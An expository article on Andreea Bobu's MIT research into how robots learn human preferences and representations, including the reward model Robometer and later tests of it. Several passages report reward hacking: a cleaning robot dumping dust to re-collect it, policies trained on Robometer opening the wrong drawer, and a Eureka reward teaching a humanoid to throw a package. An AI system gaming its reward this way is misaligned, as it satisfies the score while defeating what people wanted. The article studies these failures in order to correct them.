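# Andreea Bobu's research at MIT on robots that learn what people want

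## Bobu's aims at MIT and the doctoral work behind them

Andreea Bobu is an assistant professor at MIT who studies how robots can learn what people want from them. She belongs to the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AeroAstro) and the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), and has led the Collaborative Learning and Autonomy Research Lab (CLEAR Lab) since 2024. The lab develops agents that learn to perform tasks "for, with, and around people". Its experiments and user studies use personal robot arms and assistants built from large language models.

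According to Bobu's curriculum vitae, she earned her bachelor's degree at MIT in 2017 and her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, under the roboticist Anca Dragan. Her undergraduate research was in medical imaging, where hospital data were scarce. Audrey Woods reports in a CSAIL profile, *Human Centric Robot Learning with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Andreea Bobu*, that Bobu found human-robot interaction surprisingly similar, because people's time is valuable and a robot gets only a few data points from each person, so it has to learn a lot from each data point.

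Bobu lists three aims on her web page. The first is to get the right data for supervising an agent, either directly from people or from priors, meaning knowledge the system has before anyone teaches it. The second is to let humans and robots efficiently and interactively arrive at a shared representation of the task. The third is to measure and fix the misalignment caused by modelling people incorrectly.

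### A robot arm, a cup of coffee and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. The shortest path runs over the keyboard, but the owner would prefer a path that avoids the laptop.

A feature is one measurable aspect of the task that may matter to a person: how far the cup is from the laptop, how upright it is, how long the path is. The set of features through which the robot sees the task is its representation. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, so that the robot can pick the behaviour with the highest score. In the simplest case the reward of a trajectory ξ (the whole sequence of positions the arm passes through) is a weighted sum of its features:

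R(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights. The owner has some θ in mind but is unlikely to state it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers θ from behaviour. The owner guides the arm around the laptop by hand, and the robot looks for weights that would make that path a sensible choice.

"Sensible" needs a definition. People steer a seven-jointed arm clumsily, so it would be a mistake to assume that every demonstration is optimal. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model, on which people choose better trajectories more often, in proportion to the exponential of the reward:

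P(ξ | θ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Σ exp(R(ξ′))

The sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. A slightly worse trajectory is then slightly less likely, and a much worse one is very unlikely.

The trouble is that one demonstration fits a great many rewards. Take a toy version with two possible paths. One goes straight over the laptop. The other goes around it, which adds half a metre. The reward subtracts one penalty for crossing the laptop and another for each metre of detour, and the owner demonstrates the path around. Three quite different sets of weights explain this equally well:

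| Penalty for crossing the laptop | Penalty per metre of detour | Probability of the demonstrated path | Best path on a desk where the detour is a full metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | around the laptop |
| 2 | 2 | 0.73 | either |
| 3 | 4 | 0.73 | over the laptop |

The probability depends only on the first penalty minus half the second, and that difference is 1 in every row. So the demonstration determines only this combination of the weights, and on a wider desk one of the three robots carries coffee over the keyboard. This happens even with only two features, both of them the right ones. If the demonstrated path also stayed on the left side of the desk, a reward for keeping left would explain it too. That would be a spurious correlation, a pattern in the examples unrelated to what the owner wants.

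### Noticing that something is missing

Bobu's doctoral work began with a more basic failure, in which the user cares about something missing from the robot's list of features. No choice of weights can then be right. Keeping a probability distribution over the weights doesn't help, because the robot still treats each push on its arm as evidence about which of its hypotheses is true, without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong. Bobu's doctoral thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), gives the example of a robot with no notion of personal space. When its user pushes it away, the robot may interpret the push as a preference about the angle of the mug and spill the drink.

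Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended a 2018 conference paper into a general method for catching such cases in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They multiplied the reward in the Boltzmann model by a number β, making the probability proportional to exp(βR). The model describes someone acting at random when β = 0 and someone closer to perfect as β grows. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and her co-authors had the robot estimate it together with the weights. The robot used Bayes' rule to update a joint belief over θ and β after each demonstration or physical correction (a push that changes what the robot is doing).

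If the person keeps pressing the arm down towards the table and the robot has no feature for height above the table, the push looks pointless under every θ available to it. A model with a high β predicts purposeful behaviour, so it gives a pointless push almost no probability, while a model with β near zero makes the push about as likely as any other action. The update therefore moves the belief towards low β. The robot can use this as a warning that its features don't explain the person's behaviour and that it should be careful about learning from the push. In later work on teleoperation, which the thesis also covers, low confidence makes the robot hand control back to the user so that it doesn't keep helping towards the wrong goal.

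I would not lean too hard on β as a diagnosis, though.

A low β can mean that a feature is missing, or only that the teacher is clumsy. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), a workshop paper whose title the thesis later reused, Bobu and Peng acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart. They also describe a worse case, in which the person means something outside the robot's representation but the robot can still explain the input, so β stays high and gives no warning. According to the 2020 paper, richer sets of hypotheses make this more likely, since a flexible model can explain almost any single push. Detecting the error would take much more input, and that input would have to be varied.

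### Teaching the missing feature

One way to fill a gap the robot has detected is to ask people for full demonstrations and train a neural network to compute the reward directly from the raw state, such as the positions of all the joints and objects. The network then has to learn what matters and how to weigh those things against each other at the same time, and the more dimensions the state has, the more reward functions fit the same demonstrations.

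*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020; presented at the 2021 Human-Robot Interaction conference, HRI) introduced a method, FERL, in which the robot asks for "feature traces" instead. To teach distance from the laptop, a person places the robot's hand right above the laptop, where the feature is strong, and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable, where the feature is weak. The person repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

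From these traces the robot learns a function φ(s) that gives each state s a value between 0 and 1. Every earlier state on a trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, yields 741 comparisons. A small neural network fits them with a formula much like the Boltzmann model,

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

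which tolerates some wobbling on the way. Extra comparisons tie the starting points of all the traces to roughly the same value, and do the same for the end points. The new feature enters the reward with weight zero. The robot then goes back to the push it could not explain, adjusts the weight and replans its path.

Traces cover states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as hovering over the keyboard, and they isolate one feature from the others. The robot still has to learn from the push, or from a later demonstration, how far to detour around the laptop.

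Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a deep IRL method on a physical seven-jointed arm. In each of three tasks, they withheld one feature from the robot: the laptop, the table or the person's personal space. The deep IRL method also received the known features, and its demonstrations were longer than the traces (61 states on average). FERL's rewards were closer to the true ones at every amount of data they tried, up to ten traces or demonstrations. The deep IRL method did not improve steadily as demonstrations were added, although the researchers acknowledge that its shortcomings might disappear with still more data.

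Those traces came from an expert. For a user study the team recruited twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, who dragged a simulated arm with a cursor because the pandemic ruled out meeting in person. Each gave ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones, and rewards built on them still beat the deep IRL method, even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real arm. (Experts supplied the corrections that set the weights in both the physical and the simulated version of FERL.)

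Two details limit how general the result is. The researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify for themselves what the robot is missing. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because of spurious correlations, so someone who knew the task had to choose one or the other for the reported results.

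A journal version, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extended the approach to robots that start with no features. The person teaches each feature separately, then teaches the combined reward. But if an existing feature works badly in a new room, a robot that treats every unexplained push as a missing feature will learn a duplicate, and its list of features will keep growing. Inês Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023. According to the abstract on MIT's *Publications* page for Bobu, their method first determines whether a feature is missing or badly learned. If it is badly learned, the method expands that feature's training data instead of adding a new feature.

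### Asking which behaviours are alike

All this assumes that people can name what they care about and teach it piece by piece. That is plausible for distance from a laptop but much less so for comfort. *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives people the easier task of watching three robot trajectories and picking the two most alike. Two paths that look different on screen may both stay low over the table and far from the laptop, and someone who cares about those things will call them similar.

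The robot learns an embedding, a mapping from each trajectory to a short list of numbers. Training pulls the two chosen trajectories together and pushes the third away. If d is the squared distance between two embeddings, A and P are the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the loss for one answer is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0),

where α is a margin by which N should be farther away. Since neither of the similar trajectories has a special role, the method adds the same term with A and P swapped. The answers say nothing about which behaviour is better. Preferences come afterwards: the robot shows pairs of trajectories, asks which one the person prefers, and learns a reward on top of the embedding. Different people, or the same person on different days, can share one embedding and have different rewards.

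In simulation, the team could check the embeddings against four true features. With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL beat every alternative they tried, both at recovering those features and at predicting preferences. With only 100 queries in the harder environment, where each trajectory is a list of 2,037 numbers, SIRL without pre-training predicted preferences no better than chance. To the team's surprise, a randomly initialised embedding often did better than embeddings trained on people's preferences, probably because the trained ones had picked up patterns that happened to fit the training rewards.

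The study with people was smaller, with ten participants, 100 similarity queries each, and two features. The shared embedding was about twice as predictive of the true features as a random one, and it worked about as well for a person whose answers the team had left out of training. But the gain in learning preferences was much smaller than in simulation, and random embeddings were the only comparison. Some participants struggled when one pair of trajectories agreed about the table and another about the laptop. To answer, they had to decide whether the table or the laptop mattered more, which is very close to stating a preference. Bobu and colleagues admit this, and add that they had almost "engineered" the participants' representation by explaining the features beforehand.

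### What it means for representations to align

The thesis tries to say what all these methods are after. Its second chapter, written with Andi Peng, Pulkit Agrawal, Julie Shah and Dragan, also became a paper at HRI 2024. In its formal set-up, neither the human nor the robot sees the full state of the world. The human receives a history of observations o_H through eyes and ears, and the robot receives o_R through cameras and joint sensors. Each turns its history into a representation:

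φ_H(o_H) for the human, φ_R(o_R) for the robot.

The human's reward is a function of φ_H, and the reward the robot learns is a function of φ_R. If φ_R leaves out something that φ_H contains, the robot may be unable to learn a reward that matches the human's. A robot that copies actions directly has the same problem, because it uses φ_R to decide when to perform them.

Bobu defines representation alignment as the search for a robot representation that can easily capture the human's. Under her four conditions, the representation should contain everything relevant to the task, so that it can express the human's true objective, and leave out what is irrelevant. Learning it should take as little of the human's time and effort as possible, and people should be able to interpret it.

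These goals conflict. Raw camera images leave out very little but are full of irrelevant detail, while a hand-written list of features is easy to read but almost certainly incomplete. The chapter reviews more than 100 papers and concludes that more structure gives better alignment but always requires more human effort, whether to collect task data, build the structure or design proxy tasks like the similarity queries. FERL and SIRL are two ways of using that effort.

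Even with this definition, nobody can observe φ_H. The researchers could measure alignment in the experiments above because they had chosen the true features themselves, and in the user studies they had described those features to the participants. These studies don't answer the harder question of whether the methods recover the representation a person already has.

The representation also matters for the model of human choice. The Boltzmann model counts every trajectory separately. If ten nearly identical paths pass an obstacle on the left and one passes on the right, all with equal reward, the model gives the left side a probability of 10/11. A person would more likely see two options. *LESS is More*, which won the best paper award at HRI 2020, introduces a model in which similar trajectories share their influence on the decision. According to the abstract on MIT's page, this model explained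 people's choices better in a user study. In the thesis, Bobu presents it as a use for aligned representations, because the robot needs to know which differences a person notices in order to group paths as that person would.

### The same themes in her talks

In the abstract of a CSAIL talk, *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, Bobu illustrates misalignment with an assistive robot that moved a cup within inches of her face. The robot avoided a collision, but its representation covered nothing else. In her 2024 TEDxMIT talk, "Why Robots Aren't Superhuman in Our Human World", she said that robots do well in closed environments but struggle around people, and that "we are the problem", a line Woods quotes. Woods's profile also describes her doubts that factory demonstrations can cover the variety of people's homes, her interest in language models as a free source of human knowledge, and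 her advice not to treat human data as an oracle.

From late 2024, Bobu put more emphasis on scarce data. In the abstract of "Learning a Lot from a Little", a talk at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, she argues that robots need better data, not just more of it, and that the way to get it is to design inputs that are easy for people to give and rich in information. Feature traces fit that description well. She returned to representations in June 2025 with "Four Pillars of Human-Aligned Robot Representations", at the RSS Workshop on Learned Robot Representations (RoboReps) in Los Angeles.

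By April 2026, representation had become one part of a larger argument. In her abstract in WPI's *Robotics Engineering Colloquium Speaking Series* (2026), Bobu describes human feedback as flawed because instructions are ambiguous, demonstrations are incomplete, and a physical correction has several valid readings. She argues that context shapes these flaws in predictable ways, so a robot that models the context can recover much of what the person meant. Different kinds of feedback leave out different things and can fill each other's gaps. Feedback also makes sense only relative to how the person represents the world, as she argued in her thesis. A specific input usually reflects a broader intent that applies in other situations. In June she gave a talk with nearly the same title in Vienna, at a workshop of the robotics and automation conference ICRA 2026.

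In a November 2025 AAAI podcast episode, introduced on AIhub's *Generations in Dialogue* page, Bobu discussed privacy, personalization and the gap between what designers think they are programming and what they actually program. Her thesis gives a standard example of that gap. A designer rewards a robot for the amount of dust it collects, and the robot's best strategy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. Personalization makes such mistakes harder to rule out in advance, because what counts as "too close" differs from person to person and can change from day to day. In one scenario in the SIRL paper, the owner normally wants a mug kept well away from the laptop, but wants it close by when it holds only a shot of espresso and the rest of the table has to stay clear.

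## Teaching a robot what matters, or training it on more data

Language models could learn from the large amount of text on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of data on physical movement. Roboticists disagree about what to use instead.

Bobu told Woods that a demonstration teaches a narrow version of a task, such as picking up a mug of one colour or shape. Homes vary much more than that. People load dishwashers in their own ways, and some are frightened by a robot that moves fast near their face, while others mostly want the job done. Bobu "finds it hard to believe" that demonstrations collected in a factory could cover all of this. She doesn't object to using large amounts of data, and her group also works on generating many simulated variations of one physical demonstration. But people without training find it hard to give even one demonstration, so she wants the little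 input they give a robot to teach it what matters to them.

Companies that build general-purpose robot models expect robots to learn what matters mostly from data. The robotics company Generalist makes this case in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a post about its search for scaling laws for robots, meaning predictable improvement as data and computing power grow. With *GEN-1*, its dataset reached half a million hours of real-world experience. The company acknowledges that the model doesn't solve every task, but expects more physical experience to widen the range of tasks robots can do. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* (2026) adds that about 99% of GEN-1's parameters were new, whereas many robot models start from one already trained on images and text. The post claims that with enough data and computing power, "training from scratch always wins".

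Research from outside the company supports part of this. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), earlier experiments found that how well a robot copes with new rooms and objects follows a power law in the number of variations it trained on, so each doubling of variety brings a similar proportional gain. No one yet knows how precision improves with data, or how much data is enough. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) gives a figure of at least 1,000 to 10,000 hours for existing models that handle many tasks in new places. Many other large robot models still need extra training for the particular task, room or robot.

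In May 2025 the ICRA conference in Atlanta closed with a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, the field will probably need both data and mathematical models, and has not settled which should lead. Bobu's objection would hold even if the data side were right, because a robot that can carry a cup through any kitchen still has to learn how close to the laptop its particular owner will tolerate the cup.

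### A hot stove and an unchanged preference

That tolerance also depends on the situation. A robot arm can pass freely over a cold stove, but it should keep some distance as the stove heats up, and more once the stove is on high. If the robot learned a separate reward for each case, its owner would have to teach it again whenever the temperature changed. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that this is wasteful because the owner's preference for safety over speed hasn't changed. The heat only changes how much distance from the stove matters for safety.

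Their method starts from ordinary features φᵢ(s), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each of these base features the robot learns a calibrated feature, φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s), which takes the base value together with the full state s and returns a new value between 0 and 1. For the simulated people in their experiments, the researchers wrote down the calibrated stove distance as a formula. With distance d and heat h both running from 0 to 1, the value is 1 whenever h = 0, and otherwise

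(d + 1)² + 2(h − 1)² − 3, cut off at 0 and 1.

A value of 1 means that the robot fully respects the person's wishes about the stove. The formula gives, for example:

| Stove heat | Distance 0.5 | Distance 0.8 | Distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

If the owner gives this feature a fixed weight of 2, moving from distance 0.5 to 1.0 adds nothing to the reward when the stove is off, 0.94 at low heat and 2 at full heat.

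To learn such a feature from a person, the robot uses contextual feature queries. It shows the person two states and asks in which one it better respects a named feature, given the circumstances. The person can also call the states equal. If they do so for a near and a far position when the stove is off, the robot learns that distance doesn't matter in that case. The robot then trains a small neural network on the answers, using the formula that Feature Expansive Reward Learning used for feature traces but applying it to φ′. A tie counts as a probability of one half for each state.

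Nobody specifies which parts of the state count as context. The network has to learn from the answers that the stove's heat affects how much distance from the stove matters, and that the weight of a block in the gripper, for example, doesn't.

The robot asks about overall preferences only after it has calibrated the features. It shows pairs of states, asks which one the person likes better, and uses the answers to learn the weights in θ₁φ′₁(s) + θ₂φ′₂(s) + …. If the person later cares more about speed, the robot relearns the weights and keeps the calibrated features. Each contextual feature query concerns only one feature, so it avoids the trade-offs that made SIRL's similarity questions hard for some participants.

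The researchers tried the method in three simulated tabletop environments, in which a robot arm carries a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. The stove's heat also varies in each environment. The comparison methods learned one shared representation from preferences under 10, 25 or 50 different training rewards, so they had to learn any effect of context from those preferences. A simpler version used a single training reward. Each method got 100 queries to learn its representation when context affected one feature, and 300 when context affected all three. The researchers then taught each method ten new rewards and measured the win rate, or how often a learned reward picks the truly better of two states.

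With calibrated features, the robot needed about a tenth as many preference queries to reach the same accuracy. In the block environment, when only stove distance depended on context, its win rate after five queries was 80.2%, against 65.3% for the best comparison method. That 14.9-point gap is the "up to 15%" in the paper's abstract. When context affected all three features, the gaps after five queries were between 3.9 and 9.3 points.

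The set-up favoured the method in several ways. The simulated people's true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. In the one-feature tests, the method could use all 100 early queries on the affected feature, on the assumption that a user would know which feature that was, while the comparison method with 50 training rewards had two queries for each reward. The tenfold saving also excludes these early queries, although every method had the same number of them.

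The method also had trouble with its own motivating example. The learned features still had some influence when the stove was off or the cup was empty, and random pairs of states can miss important cases. The method also needs a list of base features, which a programmer can write, a person can teach or a language model can generate. If distance from the stove is not on that list, contextual queries will not add it.

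Twelve people then taught the system in person by answering 100 queries about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and 100 about how heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. Each participant rated the results without knowing how many answers had gone into them. On a scale from 4 to 28, the average rating rose from 12.3 for the base feature to 19.4 after 25 queries and 22.3 after 50, then barely changed (22.7 after 100). People could therefore teach the robot a relationship that they recognised as their own, although they were judging visualisations of the learned features, not a robot at work, and the researchers had told them which circumstance to teach.

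Their rules varied a good deal. Six of the twelve gave roughly the same rule for utensils, that sharper ones should stay farther away. The other six gave five different versions, one with a zone around the person that no utensil should enter. For the stove, seven agreed on a general rule and five each had their own. One wanted the robot's hand farther from a hotter stove, except when it was holding a spatula. A factory dataset could plausibly supply the majority's rule, but a robot could not learn from it which kitchen has the spatula exception.

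### Robometer and its million trajectories

Bobu has also worked on the large-data side. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reward model in March. Its 17 authors, including Bobu, come from six institutions, among them MIT, the University of Southern California and NVIDIA. Robometer is built on a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text together, and people don't have to define features for it. Given a video of a robot and an instruction, it estimates at each frame how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and whether it is complete.

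Its dataset, RBM-1M, contains more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. It deliberately includes many failures. Earlier models of this kind learned only from progress labels, which are easy to produce for a successful run because frame t out of T gets the label t/T. Failed runs have no obvious labels, since progress may rise, stall and fall back.

The team therefore trained Robometer on comparisons as well. The model predicts which of two videos carries out the instruction better, so it can learn that a success is better than a failure without a measure of how far the failure got. To generate comparisons without asking people for new labels, the researchers paired runs of one task that had different outcomes, paired videos of different tasks, and played parts of successful videos backwards. Training minimises the sum of the model's errors in predicting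 progress, comparisons and task completion.

Robometer improved on earlier reward models by an average of 14% in rank correlation, which measures how closely a model's scores match the correct order. One version of this measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 when every pair is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. On failed, mediocre and successful runs in unfamiliar scenes, Robometer scored 0.64 and the best earlier model, RoboReward, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so the larger dataset accounts for more of the gain than the new method does. But the larger dataset wasn't much use without the comparisons. A version trained on progress alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64.

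The team also used Robometer to train and improve robot policies, the learned controllers that turn what a robot sees into movements. Success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative, depending on the application. In one test, a real robot arm learning by trial and error with Robometer improved from 20% to 85% success in at most 45 minutes, while with RoboReward it reached 55%. Each policy result comes from 20 trials, so 85% means 17 successes.

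Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use "preference" to mean what a person likes, while in Robometer's training it means which of two videos shows the task done better. The two can differ. A robot that carries coffee over an open laptop and delivers it safely has done the task, but the person may not like the route it took.

### How Robometer did in later tests

Robometer's creators reported that RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. By October, Luo, Xu and colleagues had found a similar problem in Robometer (*CriticHack*, 2026). They trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer's score as the reward. For comparison, they also trained it using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They then ran the resulting policies on a real robot arm.

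| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's task record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on edited videos | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem, and neither would the usual check on a reward model, which compares its scores for a random success and a random failure. Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, little better than chance.

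Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula much like the Boltzmann model. When training keeps a policy close to where it started, the best new policy makes each behaviour more or less likely according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ),

where a smaller λ allows a bigger change. A behaviour becomes more common if it scores above the behaviours it can replace. Most of the robot's failures achieved almost nothing and scored low, so training replaced them with anything that looked like progress, including opening the wrong drawer. The researchers' repair was to render each video again with the objects the instruction doesn't mention back in their starting positions, and to score the edited version. A robot then gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer. The repair needs no human labels, but it does need a simulator that can redraw the scene.

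In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a different test. They showed models videos of successful runs and checked whether each model gave a higher score when the instruction was correct than when one detail had been changed. When that detail was the object, Robometer scored the correct instruction higher in only 54% of cases. Its overall score was 32.8, fifth among the 17 models tested without task-specific demonstrations. The leader, Flora, a reward model trained on partial outcomes and individual task steps, scored 53.0. Robometer was very good at tracking forward progress and detecting when a video ran backwards.

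Reversed video is a poor substitute for a real setback, though, because real setbacks, such as dropping a cup, happen forwards in time. Robometer was also trained partly on reversed video. In November, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots whose failures had arisen naturally. Robometer recognised 87% of the moments when a task advanced but only 26% of those when it was set back. It recognised more than half of the setbacks in which a robot undid something it had already achieved.

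It was also good at judging whole runs. The 10% of runs it scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random selection, which makes it useful for choosing training data. No evaluator handled every kind of difficult case in the benchmark, and larger versions of the same model did about as well as smaller ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues also point out that adding successful demonstrations can leave the boundary between success and subtle failure just as unclear.

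### Shared progress and personal preference

Pooled data is well suited to teaching a robot to judge progress on a task. Whether a drawer is open doesn't depend on who owns it, so a video from one laboratory is evidence about the same task in any kitchen. The right distance between a knife and a person, however, depends on what the owner wants. A million trajectories from other households might show how people's wishes vary, but the robot can't know its owner's wish until the owner gives some sign of it, so Bobu's doubts are well founded on this point. Data from other people can still reduce the number of questions the robot has to ask. Half of the participants in the calibrated-features study shared one general rule about utensils, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest starting from common preferences and then personalising.

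People share some standards that go beyond task progress. Almost anyone would object to a robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the right drawer, yet Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues list safety-critical states among the things Robometer has not learned to predict. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading robot reward models gave too much credit for unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that human evaluators would penalise. They blame a shortage of recorded bad behaviour and report that adding even a modest amount improved the models' agreement with people. Large datasets can therefore teach shared standards, provided that someone collects and releases recordings of failures.

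A supporter of scaling could reply that a personal preference is just another instruction, such as to keep the knife away, and that a capable general model can check whether the robot follows it. The *RoboValue* results partly support this. When the researchers altered a constraint in the instruction, Flora preferred the true version 99% of the time and Robometer 72%. But the owner first has to put the preference into words. The twelve participants wrote down their rules before answering any queries, and the most common rule, that sharper utensils should stay farther away, gave no distances. Their answers to the queries supplied them. The researchers did not test whether a general model could have inferred the distances from the written rule alone.

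On paper the two approaches fit together. Robometer's progress score p could become one more term in the weighted sum:

R = θ₀p + θ₁φ′₁ + θ₂φ′₂ + …

Pooled data would supply p, and the owner's answers would supply the calibrated features and the weights. Neither paper tries this, and it would not be simple. If p rewards opening the wrong drawer, a term about the laptop won't cancel the mistake. Calibrated features also need the positions of objects and the heat of the stove as numbers, while Robometer uses camera images, partly because such numbers are often unavailable outside the laboratory. Robometer criticizes most earlier methods that build rewards with language models for needing these numbers, and it counts Masked IRL, from Bobu's own lab, among those methods.

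## Using language models to interpret what people show and say

A language model might supply some of the information a robot would otherwise have to ask its owner for. Bobu told Woods that language models contain human knowledge "that I don't need to query the human for". They can also break a large task into a sequence of commands, but the robot must still work out how to turn each command into movement. On an MIT CSAIL podcast, Bobu described language as a natural way for people to tell robots what they like and dislike.

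Researchers disagree about how much of the reward a language model can supply. Some have it write the whole reward function as code. In Eureka, a well-known system, a language model writes several candidate rewards from a task description, a simulated robot trains on each, and the model revises the best one using the training statistics. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organised this trial and error as a tree search and tested it on 17 control tasks. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that rewards from both Eureka and their own system led to much higher success rates on 12 tabletop tasks than rewards written by people.

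But a robot can succeed without doing what the instruction asked. When the instruction was to push a package gently to a target, Eureka's reward trained a simulated humanoid to throw it. Lee and colleagues avoided this by using a vision-language model to identify what had gone wrong in videos of the trained robot. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also uses video to revise the reward code, because people can recognise a gait more easily than they can specify it. On a test of whether a four-legged robot cantered correctly, Eureka scored 0.8% and ROOT 70.5%. Video can't explain the whole gap, since Text2Reward, an older method that doesn't use it, scored 67.8%.

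Other researchers doubt that a description is enough to start from. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024) argue in *ELEMENTAL* that people have preferences they can't fully put into words, and that language models are poorly suited to deciding how much each feature should count. In their method, the model writes code for the features after seeing the task description and images of a demonstration, and IRL sets the weights. This raised task success by 42.3% over earlier methods. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) take a middle position by having the language model write the whole reward from expert demonstrations.

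Bobu's methods also use human demonstrations, as in two 2024 papers with Andi Peng. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues) uses a language model to guess the hidden preference that made a person behave differently in two scenes. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues) uses the model to compare a demonstration with the robot's best attempt and write code for a feature that would explain the difference. IRL then sets the feature's weight. On a scale where 1 is the best possible path, this method scored 0.90 when the laptop mattered and the goal had moved, against 0.63 if the language model also chose the weights. It had no advantage when distance from a person mattered (0.66 against 0.67).

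That comparison used GPT-4o, and a newer model might produce better weights. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants.

### Marking what an instruction concerns

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, November 2025) combines demonstrations, which show how to do a task, with instructions, which can specify what matters in it.

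A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. It represents each moment as 19 numbers: three for the position of its hand, nine for the hand's orientation, and seven for the positions of the person, the laptop and the table surface. As in earlier language-conditioned methods, a single neural network computes the reward r(s | ℓ) from this state s and the instruction ℓ, so it can serve many different preferences. With few demonstrations, such a network can easily learn a spurious correlation, such as linking a detour to the person's position when the demonstrator was avoiding the laptop.

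To prevent this, a language model reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", the relevant numbers are the positions of the hand and the laptop. During training, the method adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the network if the reward changes:

loss = IRL loss + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

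The IRL loss measures how poorly the reward fits the demonstrations under the Boltzmann-rational model. Here, mⱼ is the mark for number j, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to that number, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method averages the penalty over the training demonstrations.

If the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, training can still correct the mistake, because the penalty doesn't stop the network from receiving the position. Using the position raises one part of the loss, but ignoring it raises the other part, because the reward then explains the demonstrations badly. If the demonstrated paths clearly bend around the laptop, the network can learn to use the position despite the penalty. Setting the numbers marked irrelevant to zero would be simpler, but the network would then never receive the position, and more demonstrations couldn't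 correct the mistake.

The team tested this in simulation, where a person could want more of, want less of or not care about each of five features. With perfect masks, deletion and the penalty both beat the earlier language-conditioned method. With masks from the language model, the penalty kept its advantage, but deletion did poorly, especially as demonstrations increased. Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than the earlier method to reach a similar win rate.

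### Working out what "Stay away" means

If the owner says only "Stay away", the language model can't determine which object to mark. Masked IRL therefore first has a language model clarify the instruction, using the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. A robot with no preferences would take the shortest path, so the places where the demonstration departs from it suggest what the owner meant. If the arm swings wide of the laptop, the clarified instruction becomes "Stay away from the laptop". If the arm avoids two objects, the model can return an instruction for each.

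The researchers tested this on six preferences for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The ambiguous instructions left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The model recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, averaged over five rounds. Random guessing would correctly fill in about a third of the missing objects and half of the missing relations.

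Clarification also improved the masks. In the table, precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
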